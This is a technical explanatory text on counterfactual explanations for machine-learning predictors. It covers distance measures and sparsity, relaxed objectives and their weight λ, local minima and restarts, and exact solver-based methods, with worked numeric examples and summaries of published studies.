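distance = Σₖ |Aₖ − A′ₖ| / MADₖ

Five invented batches have sizes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.4, the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and the median of those distances (the MAD) is 0.1. If a typing error turns 0.9 into 9.0, the MAD is still 0.1, while the standard deviation rises from 0.24 to 3.46.

Dividing by the MAD removes the dependence on units. In the two-attribute problem, the choice of attribute now depends on each one's slope multiplied by its MAD. If the MADs are 0.1 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.6, so the smallest change alters the second attribute. Doubling the second attribute's unit doubles its slope to 6 and halves its MAD to 0.1, so the product is still 0.6.

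Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) makes the scale depend on the data. A given change counts as smaller in an attribute that varies a lot between examples, and the same input can get a different explanation if someone computes the MAD on another population. The formula also fails for a yes-or-no attribute when more than half the examples share one value, because the MAD is then zero. For categories, Schleich and colleagues count any change as 1.

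### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried three distance measures on the same five students. Their predictor, a small network with 941 weights, estimated a law student's first-year grade from grade-point average before law school (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. They scaled the predictions so that 0 was average, then searched for the record closest to each student's that had a prediction of 0. Students 1 and 2 had above-average predictions, so the target for them was a record with a lower prediction.

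The table shows each record as GPA / LSAT / race. "Normalised" means the distance allows for how much each entry varies, measured by the standard deviation for L2 and the MAD for L1.

| Student (prediction) | Original | Plain L2 | Normalised L2 | Normalised L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.17) | 3.1 / 39.0 / 0 | 3.0 / 39.0 / 0.3 | 3.0 / 37.0 / 0.2 | 3.1 / 35.0 / 0.1 |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7 / 48.0 / 0 | 3.5 / 47.9 / 0.9 | 3.5 / 39.5 / 0.4 | 3.7 / 33.5 / 0.0 |
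| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3 / 28.0 / 1 | 3.5 / 28.1 / −0.3 | 3.5 / 39.8 / 0.4 | 3.3 / 34.4 / 0.1 |
| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4 / 28.5 / 1 | 2.6 / 28.6 / −0.4 | 2.7 / 37.4 / 0.2 | 2.4 / 39.3 / 0.2 |
| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7 / 18.3 / 0 | 2.9 / 18.4 / −1.0 | 2.8 / 28.1 / −0.4 | 2.7 / 35.8 / 0.1 |

Under plain L2 distance, the exam score hardly changes, because one exam point counts as much as one GPA point even though exam scores vary by dozens of points and GPAs by only a few. Most of the change is in race, which gets values such as 0.9 and −1.0 that don't describe any real person.

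To get rid of these values, Wachter and colleagues ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. Race came out as 0 every time, and the other two entries (GPA / LSAT) came out as follows:

| Student | Plain L2 | Normalised L2 | Normalised L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 34.0 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
| 2 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
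| 3 | 5.3 / 28.9 | 3.4 / 33.4 | 3.3 / 33.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 / 29.4 | 2.6 / 35.7 | 2.4 / 35.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

When race can no longer vary freely, plain L2 changes GPA instead, giving values of −1.6 and 8.4. Normalising keeps GPA within a sensible range, and normalised L1 also leaves it unchanged, to the one decimal place shown, for all five students. Student 1's explanation is then simply that with an exam score of 34.0, the prediction would have been average.

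Most of the improvement came from the scaling. Switching from L2 to L1 then removed GPA changes of 0.1 or 0.2, which shortens the explanation but hardly changes its content. The normalised L2 formula still depends somewhat on units, because as printed it divides each squared change by the standard deviation rather than the variance. If an attribute is measured in units twice as large, its squared changes become four times smaller but its standard deviation only halves, so its contribution to the distance halves.

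For both black students, the final explanation changes race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depends on race. The explanations for the three white students leave race out, though the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. Sparsity makes this easier to forget, because sparse explanations leave attributes out by design.

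They also ran normalised L1 on a diabetes risk model with eight inputs, this time keeping each input within the range seen in the training data. Two of the three explanations they print change only the insulin level, and the third changes both insulin and glucose.

### Distance in pixels or in attributes

In image explanations there is a second choice to make, because the distance can compare two lists of attributes or two pictures. The Livermore group switched from pictures to attributes in July 2020. Liu and colleagues had used L1 on pixels in 2019, and their mid-2020 workshop paper left the norm open. In the full paper, Liu and colleagues chose L1 on attributes in order to get a sparser and so more understandable explanation:

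pixel distance: ‖I − G(I; A′)‖

attribute distance: ‖A − A′‖₁

Pixel distance favors changes that are hard to see. Porosity appears in a micrograph as pinholes a few pixels wide, whereas a change in crystal size alters much of the tile. Suppose that for the invented tile, adding or subtracting 0.1 of size alters 40% of the 65,536 pixels by 30 brightness steps each, and 0.1 of porosity alters 1% of them by 100 steps each. The total change in brightness is then twelve times as large for size as for porosity. Suppose also that 0.1 less size raises the prediction by 100 psi, as before, and 0.1 more porosity raises it by 30 psi.

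The target is still 200 psi higher. Either reducing size by 0.2 or raising porosity by 0.667 would reach it. The size change is smaller in attribute distance (0.2 against 0.667), but the porosity change is smaller in pixel distance (about 0.44 million brightness steps against 1.57 million). A chemist would find the porosity change an odd choice, because it alters the powder far more in order to keep the picture more similar.

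The same bias applies to faces. Adding glasses alters fewer pixels than changing hair colour, so pixel distance favours glasses even if the predictor responds equally to both. Changing the lighting alters almost every pixel, so it counts as a very large change, though a person would describe it in one word.

Using L1 on pixels doesn't make the list of attributes sparse either. It favors images in which most pixels are exactly unchanged, and changing one or two attributes rarely produces such an image. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that Revise, a method that searches a latent code with an L1 penalty on pixels, need not find sparse solutions, because it makes its changes in the code.

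One advantage of pixel distance is that it includes side effects. When the TATB generator raises facetness, it also tends to shrink the crystals and make their sizes more varied. Attribute distance counts only the change in facetness, while pixel distance counts everything that changes in the image. Pixel distance also includes the generator's copying errors, which exist before any attribute has moved, so it doesn't start at zero.

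Attribute distance seems the better choice for a reader who will act on the list of attributes, as long as someone also checks the images for unlisted changes.

### Attributes that vary together

All the distances so far treat attributes as independent. Attributes in real data seldom are, so a change that is small in each attribute can still produce an input that rarely occurs.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by treating changes that produce unusual combinations as larger. In the two-attribute problem, suppose both attributes have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, so that examples high in one are nearly always high in the other. The closest change is then (0.288, 0.283), which raises both. If the correlation is −0.9 instead, the closest change is (0.765, −0.353), which lowers the second attribute even though this works against the target. Neither change is sparse,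 since a sparse change would move one attribute while holding the other fixed, and strongly correlated attributes rarely vary that way.

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, trace the problem to a hidden assumption. For a linear predictor, minimising the squared prediction error plus a squared distance is the same as starting with a bell curve centred on the original input, updating it with the desired prediction, and taking the most probable point. The starting curve contains no information about the rest of the data, and their plots show that the resulting counterfactuals can lie where data are very unlikely to occur. They propose treating the original and the counterfactual as a pair drawn from the same data distribution. A number α sets how similar the two must be, from 0, where the counterfactual is an independent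 draw, to 1, where the two are identical.

Wachter and colleagues defended the simpler distance, L1. A counterfactual can help a person check their record for mistakes, and L1 suits this use because mistakes in separate entries may well be independent, even if the true values are not. They also doubted that companies could accurately model how the entries depend on each other and then explain those models to the public. This defence is fair for someone checking a loan file, but it helps a chemist less, because nobody can order a powder with only one property changed if the process that changes it also changes another.

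### Getting exact zeros

Ordinary gradient descent seldom makes an attribute's change, d, exactly zero, even when the best L1 answer does. The slope of |d| is +1 when d is positive and −1 when d is negative, however small d is. The pull towards zero therefore doesn't weaken as d shrinks, and a step of fixed length overshoots zero.

The two-attribute problem shows this. Let the search lower

½ × (2 − 4a − 3b)² + 0.5 × (|a| + |b|)

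with a step size of 0.04, starting from no change. The first step goes to (0.32, 0.24), which is the L2 answer, because the gradient of the prediction term points in the direction 4 to 3. The L1 term then slowly transfers the change from the second attribute to the first. After 70 steps the second change is down to 0.0024. The next step takes it to −0.0008, the one after that throws it back up to 0.036, and it repeats the same eight values for ever.

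A proximal method handles the L1 term separately. It first takes a gradient step on the rest of the objective, which gives a provisional change z. It then moves z towards zero by a fixed threshold t, and stops at zero if z is no further away than that:

S(z) = z − t if z > t

S(z) = 0 if −t ≤ z ≤ t

S(z) = z + t if z < −t

This operation is called soft-thresholding. The threshold is normally the step size times the weight on the L1 term, here 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. On the same problem, the first step again goes to (0.32, 0.24), and soft-thresholding reduces it to (0.30, 0.22). On the seventieth step, the provisional second change is 0.0192, which is below the threshold, so it becomes exactly 0 and stays there. The first change settles at 0.469 rather than 0.5 because the L1 term also reduces the total change, by an amount that depends on the relative weights of the two terms.

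Plain gradient descent comes close to the same answer, and a user could round small values to zero by hand. But the user would have to choose a cut-off, and a small value might be a real part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues solve their L1 problem by gradient descent, and the single tiles they show still change all four attributes. A curved predictor could require all four changes, or some of the small ones could be artifacts of the search. The same uncertainty applies to the race values of 0.1 in the law-school results, which also came from a gradient method.

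Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used soft-thresholding to find a slightly different kind of explanation, "pertinent negatives", which are features whose absence keeps an input in its present class. Their search can therefore only add features. For a handwritten 3, it adds a short horizontal line at the top, which changes the prediction to 5, so the digit is classified as a 3 partly because that line is missing. The penalty is a weighted L1 distance plus the squared L2 distance. Each round takes a gradient step on everything except the L1 term, applies the soft threshold, clips the result to the allowed range, and adds momentum from the previous round. (Their printed formula uses the L1 weight as the threshold, without the step size.) The method finally keeps the version with the smallest penalty among those that changed the class.

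They also tested it on a network that rated a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk. Experts looked at 45 invoices and accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7% of them. The two other methods in the test produce nothing equivalent, so that figure has no baseline. For one invoice rated medium risk, the search found what would have made it high risk, because that class was nearer than low risk. If the user sets no target, the distance determines both the class to aim for and the change that reaches it.

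Sadiku and colleagues extend proximal steps to the stricter penalties with p below 1, and to a fixed limit on the number of changes. With a limit of m, their method takes a gradient step each round, keeps the m most useful changes and resets all the others to their original values. This lets the user set the maximum number of changes directly, which a penalty doesn't. Finding the best answer under such a limit is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Their method is guaranteed only to settle at a point where small moves bring no further improvement.

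The example of turning a 9 into a 4 also shows that changing only a few pixels isn't enough to make a good explanation. With only a sparsity term, the search altered a few pixels that fooled the classifier, and the result looked like an adversarial attack. The search needed another term that rewards resemblance to real 4s.

### Sparsity without named attributes

Without named attributes, a search can still try to change only a few of the features that a network has learned. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) does this by training a generator to represent different properties with different numbers in its latent code, and by adding a sparsity constraint to the search over that code.

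*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (Carlyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's internal features as a list of numbers that are mostly zero, each ideally standing for a single visual trait. An extra loss encourages the search to change few traits. In tests on smiles and age in two collections of celebrity faces, the extra loss raised the sparsity score on three of the four tests, from 0.70 to 0.76, 0.75 to 0.82 and 0.79 to 0.88. On the fourth, age in high-resolution faces, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.62, and the share of edits that changed the prediction fell from 99.9% to 97.7%. A rival method, RCSB, still had the better sparsity score on two of the four tests, and its edited faces were closer to real photographs on all four.

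Carlyn and colleagues also make edits spatially sparse. A short first search records where in the latent code the gradients are large, and a second search can change only those places. On 100 images of horses and zebras, this raised the sparsity score from 0.56 to 0.81, and the predicted class changed in 99% of cases. A person still has to identify what changed, but has a smaller area to examine.

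### Is a smaller change easier to understand?

The case for small and sparse changes depends on people finding them easier to understand. Wachter and colleagues write that such explanations are much easier to communicate and comprehend, and Sadiku and colleagues say that studies support this for shorter explanations. However, there is little direct evidence. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey that found only 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compared competing methods in tests with users.

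Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, ran one such comparison as an online game. Players fed imaginary aliens for 12 rounds, choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. After every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the better meal closest to the one they had chosen. The other group saw the closest better meal that also appeared in the model's training data, which was usually further from their choice.

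The researchers expected the realistic examples to teach people more. After they excluded careless players, 74 remained. The group with the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, but the difference averaged over the whole game was not statistically significant. Both groups rated the feedback about equally useful.

A questionnaire afterwards gave less clear results. When asked which of the five plants mattered, players given the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 correctly on average, not reliably better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The other group averaged 3.21, which was better than guessing, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Small corrections therefore seem to have helped people play well without helping them state the rule, which is what a scientist usually wants to know.

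Delaney and colleagues had people make the counterfactuals. They showed 42 participants handwritten digits that a network had misread, gave them the correct label, and let them draw or erase until they thought the network would get it right. They told one group to make the smallest changes possible. They then gave the same digits to four computer methods. People made meaningful edits that were larger than the minimum and brought the digit closer to a typical example of its class. A pilot with drawings of everyday objects had only five participants.

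This is evidence against the idea that people would naturally give the nearest counterfactual, but it is weaker evidence against giving them minimal changes to read. The participants couldn't see the network's boundary, so they couldn't find the smallest edit that would cross it, and anyone asked to help a program recognise a 5 has good reason to draw a clear one. They were also editing pixels, where the smallest change is often invisible, whereas a person can read and picture a change of 0.2 in crystal size.

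Neither study isolates the effect of sparsity. In the alien game, the two kinds of feedback differed in their distance from the player's choice, not specifically in how many plants they changed. A direct test would keep the total change the same but show some people explanations that change one attribute and others explanations that change four, then ask both groups to predict the model's output for new inputs.

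## Reaching the target: from a hard constraint to a search

We can rank the changes that reach the target by distance, but finding one requires solving R(G(I; A′)) = p for A′. R and G are both neural networks, so we can't isolate A′ algebraically. Gradient descent uses slopes to search for a solution instead, but each slope describes the predictor only near the current point.

### Why descent can get stuck

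Suppose a prediction depends on a single attribute a, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0. The user wants a prediction of 1, and the predictor follows this invented curve:

prediction = 0.8 + (100/27) × (a − 0.3)² × (a − 0.75)

| Attribute | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

As the attribute increases, the prediction climbs to 0.8, dips to 0.75 and then climbs to the target. Gradient descent on the squared gap raises the attribute to 0.3 and stops there, because the gradient is zero at the first peak. To reach the target, where the attribute is 0.9, the search would have to pass through the dip, where the squared gap rises from 0.04 to 0.0625, and descent doesn't take steps that increase the squared gap.

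In a convex problem, a search that can no longer improve by small steps has found the best answer. A problem is convex if the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points and the quantity to be minimised is bowl-shaped along every such line.

The condition R(G(I; A′)) = p usually violates the first requirement. On the curve above, the attribute values 0.19, 0.45 and 0.71 all give a prediction of 0.775, but the values between them don't. With several attributes, the points that meet the target usually form a curved surface, so the midpoint between two of them rarely meets it. The two-attribute predictor from the previous section is an exception. The points that meet its target lie on the straight line 4a + 3b = 2, and the whole problem is convex.

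In their 2019 and 2020 papers, Liu and colleagues gave non-convexity as their reason for softening the constraint. Softening makes the problem suitable for gradient descent, but the problem is still non-convex because the dip remains. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) point out in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* that the problem is generally NP-hard when the predictor is a neural network, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

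### The relaxed objective and its gradient

The softened, or relaxed, version drops the condition and charges for missing the target instead:

minimise λ × prediction loss + ‖A′ − A‖₁ over A′

The weight λ sets how much a miss costs compared with a unit of change in the attributes. The distance is L1, for the sake of sparse answers. If r is the current prediction, R(G(I; A′)), and the prediction loss is the squared gap, the objective for four attributes is

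J = λ(r − p)² + |A′₁ − A₁| + |A′₂ − A₂| + |A′₃ − A₃| + |A′₄ − A₄|

By the chain rule, the slope of J with respect to attribute k is

∂J/∂A′ₖ = 2λ(r − p) × Σⱼ (∂r/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂A′ₖ) + sign(A′ₖ − Aₖ)

where xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j. The sum is the slope of the prediction, which back-propagation supplies. The last term is +1 if the attribute is above its original value and −1 if it is below. At the original value the L1 term has a kink and no single slope, and the attribute stays where it is unless the prediction term pulls on it with a strength greater than 1.

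For the invented tile, the prediction is 200 psi too low and falls by 1,000 psi per unit of size, so the prediction term is 2λ × (−200) × (−1,000) = 400,000λ. Size begins to fall only if λ is greater than 1/400,000. This term shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, and the search stops when the term equals 1, which happens 1/(2,000λ) psi from the target. Getting within 3 psi requires a λ of at least 1/6,000.

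These numbers look odd because of the units. If the predictor gave predictions in thousands of psi, the same search would need a λ of at least 167, a million times as large. Values of λ are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies' predictions have the same scale.

### What the relaxation costs

The two-attribute example, in which 4a + 3b has to equal 2, shows exactly what is lost. The relaxed objective with squared loss is

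λ(2 − 4a − 3b)² + |a| + |b|

As before, the best answer leaves b at 0. The slope with respect to a is then −8λ(2 − 4a) + 1, which is zero when

2 − 4a = 1/(8λ)

The left-hand side is the gap between the prediction and the target, so the prediction stops short by 1/(8λ). If λ is 1/16 or less, this formula gives a shortfall of at least 2, which is the entire rise needed, so nothing moves. No finite λ removes the shortfall, because the squared loss is almost flat close to the target and the last bit of movement would add more to the distance than it takes off the loss.

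With the absolute gap in place of the squared one, the objective is λ|2 − 4a − 3b| + |a| + |b|. Each unit increase in a now lowers the gap term by 4λ and raises |a| by 1, all the way to the target. If λ is below 1/4, any change raises the objective, so the best answer is to change nothing. If λ is above 1/4, the best answer is a = 0.5, which meets the target exactly. If λ equals 1/4, every value of a from 0 to 0.5 is equally good.

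| λ | Squared loss: change in a | Rise in prediction | Absolute loss: change in a | Rise in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.344 | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.396 | 1.583 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.469 | 1.875 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 1.988 | 0.5 | 2 |

The soft-thresholding search in the previous section settled at 0.469, the value in the fourth row, because its objective was this one scaled by one half.

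The difference matters for reading the 2020 crystal study, in which Liu and colleagues print the prediction loss as ‖p − R(G(I; A′))‖₂, without a square. For a single predicted number, this is the absolute gap, but they describe the term in the next sentence as mean squared error, which is the squared gap. If the code used the absolute gap, a large enough λ puts the search's optimum exactly at the target. If it used the squared gap, the optimum always falls slightly short, and the attribute changes in the published charts are slightly too small for the stated target.

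Neither loss is better in every way. The gradient of the absolute loss with respect to the prediction is as large at 1 psi from the target as at 200 psi, so a search with a fixed step size keeps overshooting unless the steps are made smaller towards the end. With the squared loss, the gradient shrinks as the prediction nears the target, so the steps get smaller automatically.

### Crossing a boundary and hitting a number

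When the target is a class, the prediction only has to land on the right side of a boundary. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy as the loss for their faces and digits. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class, the loss is −log q. This loss keeps falling as q increases, even after the prediction has crossed the boundary, so it doesn't indicate that the search should stop there.

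Suppose the two attributes feed a classifier instead, whose score starts at −2 and changes by 4a + 3b. The class flips at a score of 0, where q is 0.5. The relaxed search settles at

q = 1 − 1/(4λ)

The best relaxed answer starts to move when λ passes about 0.28 and crosses the boundary when λ passes 0.5. At λ = 2 it reaches q = 0.875 by changing the first attribute by 0.99, nearly twice the 0.5 needed to flip the class. A larger λ brings the relaxed answer closer to the exact one when the target is numerical, but with a class target and cross-entropy, a λ larger than necessary makes the explanation worse because it produces a larger change than the flip needs.

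One remedy is to stop at the first step that changes the class. Another is to go past that point and then move back toward the original input. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a search method for tabular data, does this by repeatedly halving the interval between the answer and the original input, for up to 20 rounds. It keeps the result only if it still gives the target class.

A numerical target has a different difficulty. A computer seldom lands on an exact value, so *One Explanation to Rule them All* (2022) allows each regressor a tolerance around its target. The R software package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) lets the user give an interval for the desired prediction, and accepts an interval of class probabilities as well. An interval turns the regressor into something like a classifier with two classes, inside and outside. Pal and colleagues write this as one inequality:

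max(low − prediction, prediction − high) ≤ 0

The interval needs to be chosen with some thought, because asking for "a different answer" is meaningful with a classifier, but almost any tiny edit changes a regressor's output. *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (2021) warns that applying the classifier's idea to regression can produce counterfactuals too similar to the input to be informative.

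A chemist who asks for 1,800 psi would presumably also accept 1,850. But if the predictor is continuous and the powder starts below 1,800, the closest edit that gives at least 1,800 gives exactly 1,800, because the straight line from any edit that overshoots back to the original passes through 1,800 at a shorter distance. The two requests can lead to different edits when an attribute can only be 0 or 1. For example, adding glasses to a face may move an age prediction from 38 to 43, and no value between 0 and 1 corresponds to a real face.

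### The search, step by step

The search for a numerical target takes as input the image I, its attributes A, the target p, a tolerance, a step size η and a small initial value of λ.

1. Run the predictor on the unedited copy, G(I; A), and record the prediction. If it is already within the tolerance, stop and report that no attribute has to change.
2. Set A′ to A.
3. Run both networks forwards, compute the gradient of the relaxed objective by back-propagation, and replace A′ with A′ − η × gradient. A proximal step can handle the L1 term here.
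4. Clip A′ to the allowed range. For the TATB attributes, any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. Reset any frozen attribute to its original value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until A′ hardly moves or the search reaches a limit on the number of steps.
6. Compare the prediction with the target. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, raise λ and return to step 3 from the current A′. If λ has reached its own limit, go to step 8.
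7. If the gap is within the tolerance, save A′. Then try a λ halfway between the last one that failed and the smallest one that succeeded, and repeat until the two are close.
8. Start again from random attribute values and the first λ, several times over. The distance is still measured from A.
9. Report the saved A′ with the smallest distance, along with its edited image and the prediction it actually reached. If no run succeeded, report a failure and the closest prediction found.

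Step 6 follows Wachter and colleagues, who solve the relaxed problem, then increase λ and solve again until the answer is close enough. Fatemi and colleagues raise the weight on their prediction loss in the same way. Step 7 follows Liu and colleagues (2019), who suggest finding λ by bisection to get the minimum change.

On the two-attribute problem with squared loss and a tolerance of 0.1, suppose λ starts at 0.1 and grows fivefold each time. The gap is 1.25 at λ = 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 2.5, which is within the tolerance. Bisection between 0.5 and 2.5 then tests 1.5 (a gap of 0.083, pass), 1 (0.125, fail) and 1.25 (0.1, just a pass). The change in the first attribute shrinks from 0.4875 to 0.475, a small gain that comes entirely from letting the gap grow to the full tolerance. For the classifier above, a fivefold jump from λ = 0.4 to 2 would nearly double the change, and bisection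 would undo almost all of the excess.

Bisection assumes that if one value of λ succeeds, every larger value succeeds too. This holds when each descent finds the best point for its λ, but a dip in the curve can prevent that. On the one-attribute curve, the search can end near 0.8 for two reasons. When λ is below about 15, stopping there is the best answer to the relaxed problem because the higher prediction isn't worth the extra distance. Raising λ removes this reason. When λ is larger, a better answer exists near 0.9, but a search that starts from 0 still ends near 0.3, and raising λ further doesn't help.

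Random restarts help in the second case. With a large λ, a search on that curve reaches the target if it starts above about 0.6, as about 40% of random starts do. Ten random starts would all fail about 0.6% of the time. With more attributes, the share of starting points that lead to the target can be far smaller, and a failed run doesn't show how small. Wachter and colleagues used restarts in all their searches and kept the best result. They also suggest offering the different minima to the user as alternative explanations.

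The remaining steps also affect the answer. Wachter and colleagues set a target risk score of 0.5 for their diabetes model, and all three of the explanations they print reach 0.51. This difference is harmless as long as the explanation includes the actual score, as theirs do. Clipping keeps each attribute within its range, but it can't rule out implausible combinations of permitted values.

The search can also fail because no solution exists. The Livermore predictor ends in a layer with tanh activations, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so its predictions have a minimum and a maximum. No attributes can reach a target above the maximum, however many times the search restarts. This failure looks the same as a search that got stuck, so step 9 should report "none found" and never "none exists".

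### Russell's objection

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, objects to the penalty itself. A counterfactual should meet its target very precisely, which requires a large λ, but a large λ turns the objective into a "deep narrow valley" around the decision boundary. Sparse answers make the optimization even harder because they sit at the kinks of the L1 distance, where the gradient jumps.

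The two-attribute problem shows how much the valley slows a search down. The valley's floor is the line 4a + 3b = 2. At a distance t from the floor, the prediction is off by 5t, the loss is 25λt² and the gradient is 50λt. A step size above 0.04/λ sends the search to the other side, further from the floor than it started. Along the floor, the loss is zero and only the L1 distance changes. Moving one unit along it adds 0.6 to a and subtracts 0.8 from b, which lowers the L1 distance by 0.2. With the largest safe step size, each step along the floor therefore covers only 0.2 × 0.04/λ = 0.008/λ.

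The path along the valley floor from the L2 answer, (0.32, 0.24), to the L1 answer, (0.5, 0), is 0.3 long. Following it takes about 38 steps when λ is 1 and 3,750 when λ is 100. With a neural network the valley also bends, and Russell compares it to the Rosenbrock or "banana" function, a test problem known to be difficult for optimisers.

Raising λ gradually partly avoids this problem. At λ = 1 the valley is still wide, and a search with soft-thresholding sets b to exactly 0. As λ increases further, the search only has to move a from 0.469 towards 0.5. This works less well if the best set of attributes changes as λ grows.

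The precision needed also depends on the use. A lender still refuses an applicant who ends up slightly below the threshold. The TATB predictor, however, is off by about 3% on average, or around 50 psi for the invented tile, so a chemist gains nothing from hitting 1,800 psi exactly, and a moderate λ is enough.

### Solving the linear case exactly

Russell's alternative keeps the constraint and gives the problem to a solver. It applies when the predictor is linear, meaning that each attribute adds a fixed amount per unit. The only part of the problem that isn't linear is then the absolute value in the distance, and a standard device removes it. In a slightly simpler form than Russell's, it splits each attribute's change into a rise u and a fall v, neither of them negative:

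minimise u₁ + v₁ + u₂ + v₂

subject to 4(u₁ − v₁) + 3(u₂ − v₂) ≥ 2

This is a linear program, for which fast, exact methods have existed for decades. It needs no λ or step size and leaves no shortfall, and the solver returns u₁ = 0.5 with everything else at 0. If a linear program has a best answer, at least one is at a corner of the permitted region. The classic simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it searches the kinks that cause problems for gradient descent.

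Attributes with categories need extra variables. In credit records from the scoring company FICO, the months since a person's last missed payment can be an ordinary count or one of three codes, such as −7 for "condition not met". The difference between −7 and −8 isn't one month. Russell gives each code its own variable, which must be 0 or 1, and requires that exactly one code or the ordinary count is in use. These whole-number variables make the problem a mixed-integer program. Changing a code can move the prediction past the target without ever equalling it, so Russell also requires the prediction only to be on the right side of the target.

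Wachter and colleagues ran their law-school search once for each value of race. Doing the same for every combination of codes in the FICO records would take about 4 million runs by Russell's estimate, compared with one run of the integer program.

The exact method works only for linear models. Logistic regression qualifies because its curved output depends on a linear score, which the solver can use instead. Russell notes that for linear classifiers the penalised objective is already convex, with a single minimum. The exact method therefore solves the problems with λ and with categories, but only for models where descent could not get stuck in a local minimum anyway. Solving the local-minimum problem requires a solver that can handle the neural network itself.

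### Guarantees for neural networks

Many neural networks are closer to linear than they look. Their units mostly apply a function called ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear. A solver can represent each unit by a switch δ that is 0 or 1. If z is the number going into a unit and ẑ the number coming out, and z always lies between −3 and 5, four inequalities are enough:

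ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ 5δ, ẑ ≤ z + 3(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force ẑ to equal z. When δ is 0, the first and third force ẑ to be 0. The encoding is therefore exact. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) used it in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*.

*CONFEX* (2025) states that a solver is guaranteed to return a valid and optimal counterfactual if one exists, whereas gradient methods can miss it or return a worse one. The encoding also covers decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The model can end in a sigmoid or softmax, the functions that turn scores into probabilities, because the solver can work with the scores instead.

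*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced an earlier system, MACE, which translates the model into logic and uses a solver to check whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance. If one exists, MACE tries a smaller distance; otherwise, it tries a larger one. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten checks narrow the smallest distance to within a thousandth. Each negative result proves that no counterfactual exists within the distance tested, so MACE also returns a lower bound on the smallest distance, which gradient descent does not provide.

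This search can take a long time. A network with 20 ReLU units has up to 2²⁰ on-off patterns, about a million, and each additional unit doubles that number. Mohammadi and colleagues report that MACE's solver might never finish on a network of that size. They made the search faster by first looking within a very small distance of the original input, doubling the distance until they found a counterfactual, and then narrowing it by bisection. Within a small region, many units can't switch between on and off, so the solver can fix their states in advance.

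The tests used networks with two layers of ten units and 500 people from each of three data sets. The version that minimised distance directly found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a popular gradient method, and took less time. DiCE also found no counterfactual for two of the 500 people in one data set. On larger networks, though, rounding errors in the solver sometimes made it miss counterfactuals or return more distant ones, so the guarantee did not always hold in practice.

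Pal and colleagues measured how far the guarantee stretches in 2026. They gave one of these exact methods 60 seconds per question, on networks with 64 units in each layer. This table covers 600 questions at each depth, with L1 distance:

| Layers | Exact method found an answer | Proved an answer closest | Median time | DASH found an answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 2 s | 99.7% | 0.03 s |
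| 4 | 81.0% | 46.8% | 60 s | 99.5% | 0.05 s |
| 8 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 60 s | 99.2% | 0.07 s |

The exact method also proved that four of the 1,800 questions in the table have no answer, and none of the other methods found one for them.

DASH gives no such proofs, so an answer may still exist when it returns nothing. It keeps a set of up to 16 promising inputs and tries changing one attribute at a time. It then uses the gradient at each input to estimate the distance to the boundary and tests several step lengths around that estimate.

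The certified answers let us check how well gradient searches perform. Pal and colleagues ran a Wachter-style search with ten restarts and 100 steps for each λ, increasing λ fivefold each time. On the 1,071 questions with a proven closest answer under L1, the search came within 5% of the smallest distance 76.8% of the time, compared with 99.0% for DASH. Its worst answer was 87 times as far away as the closest one. These were the easier questions, since the solver had finished them. The team also wrote its own version of the older method and chose the settings, so a different version or other settings might have done better.

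On FICO's home-equity loan records, which have 23 attributes, the Wachter-style search on eight-layer networks typically changed 20 attributes, and nine or ten of those could return to their original values without losing the target class. DASH typically changed two, with a slightly smaller total distance. An L1 penalty alone therefore doesn't make a gradient search sparse. Before interpreting a small change in a backward explanation, it is worth restoring that attribute's original value and rerunning the predictor to see whether the change was needed.

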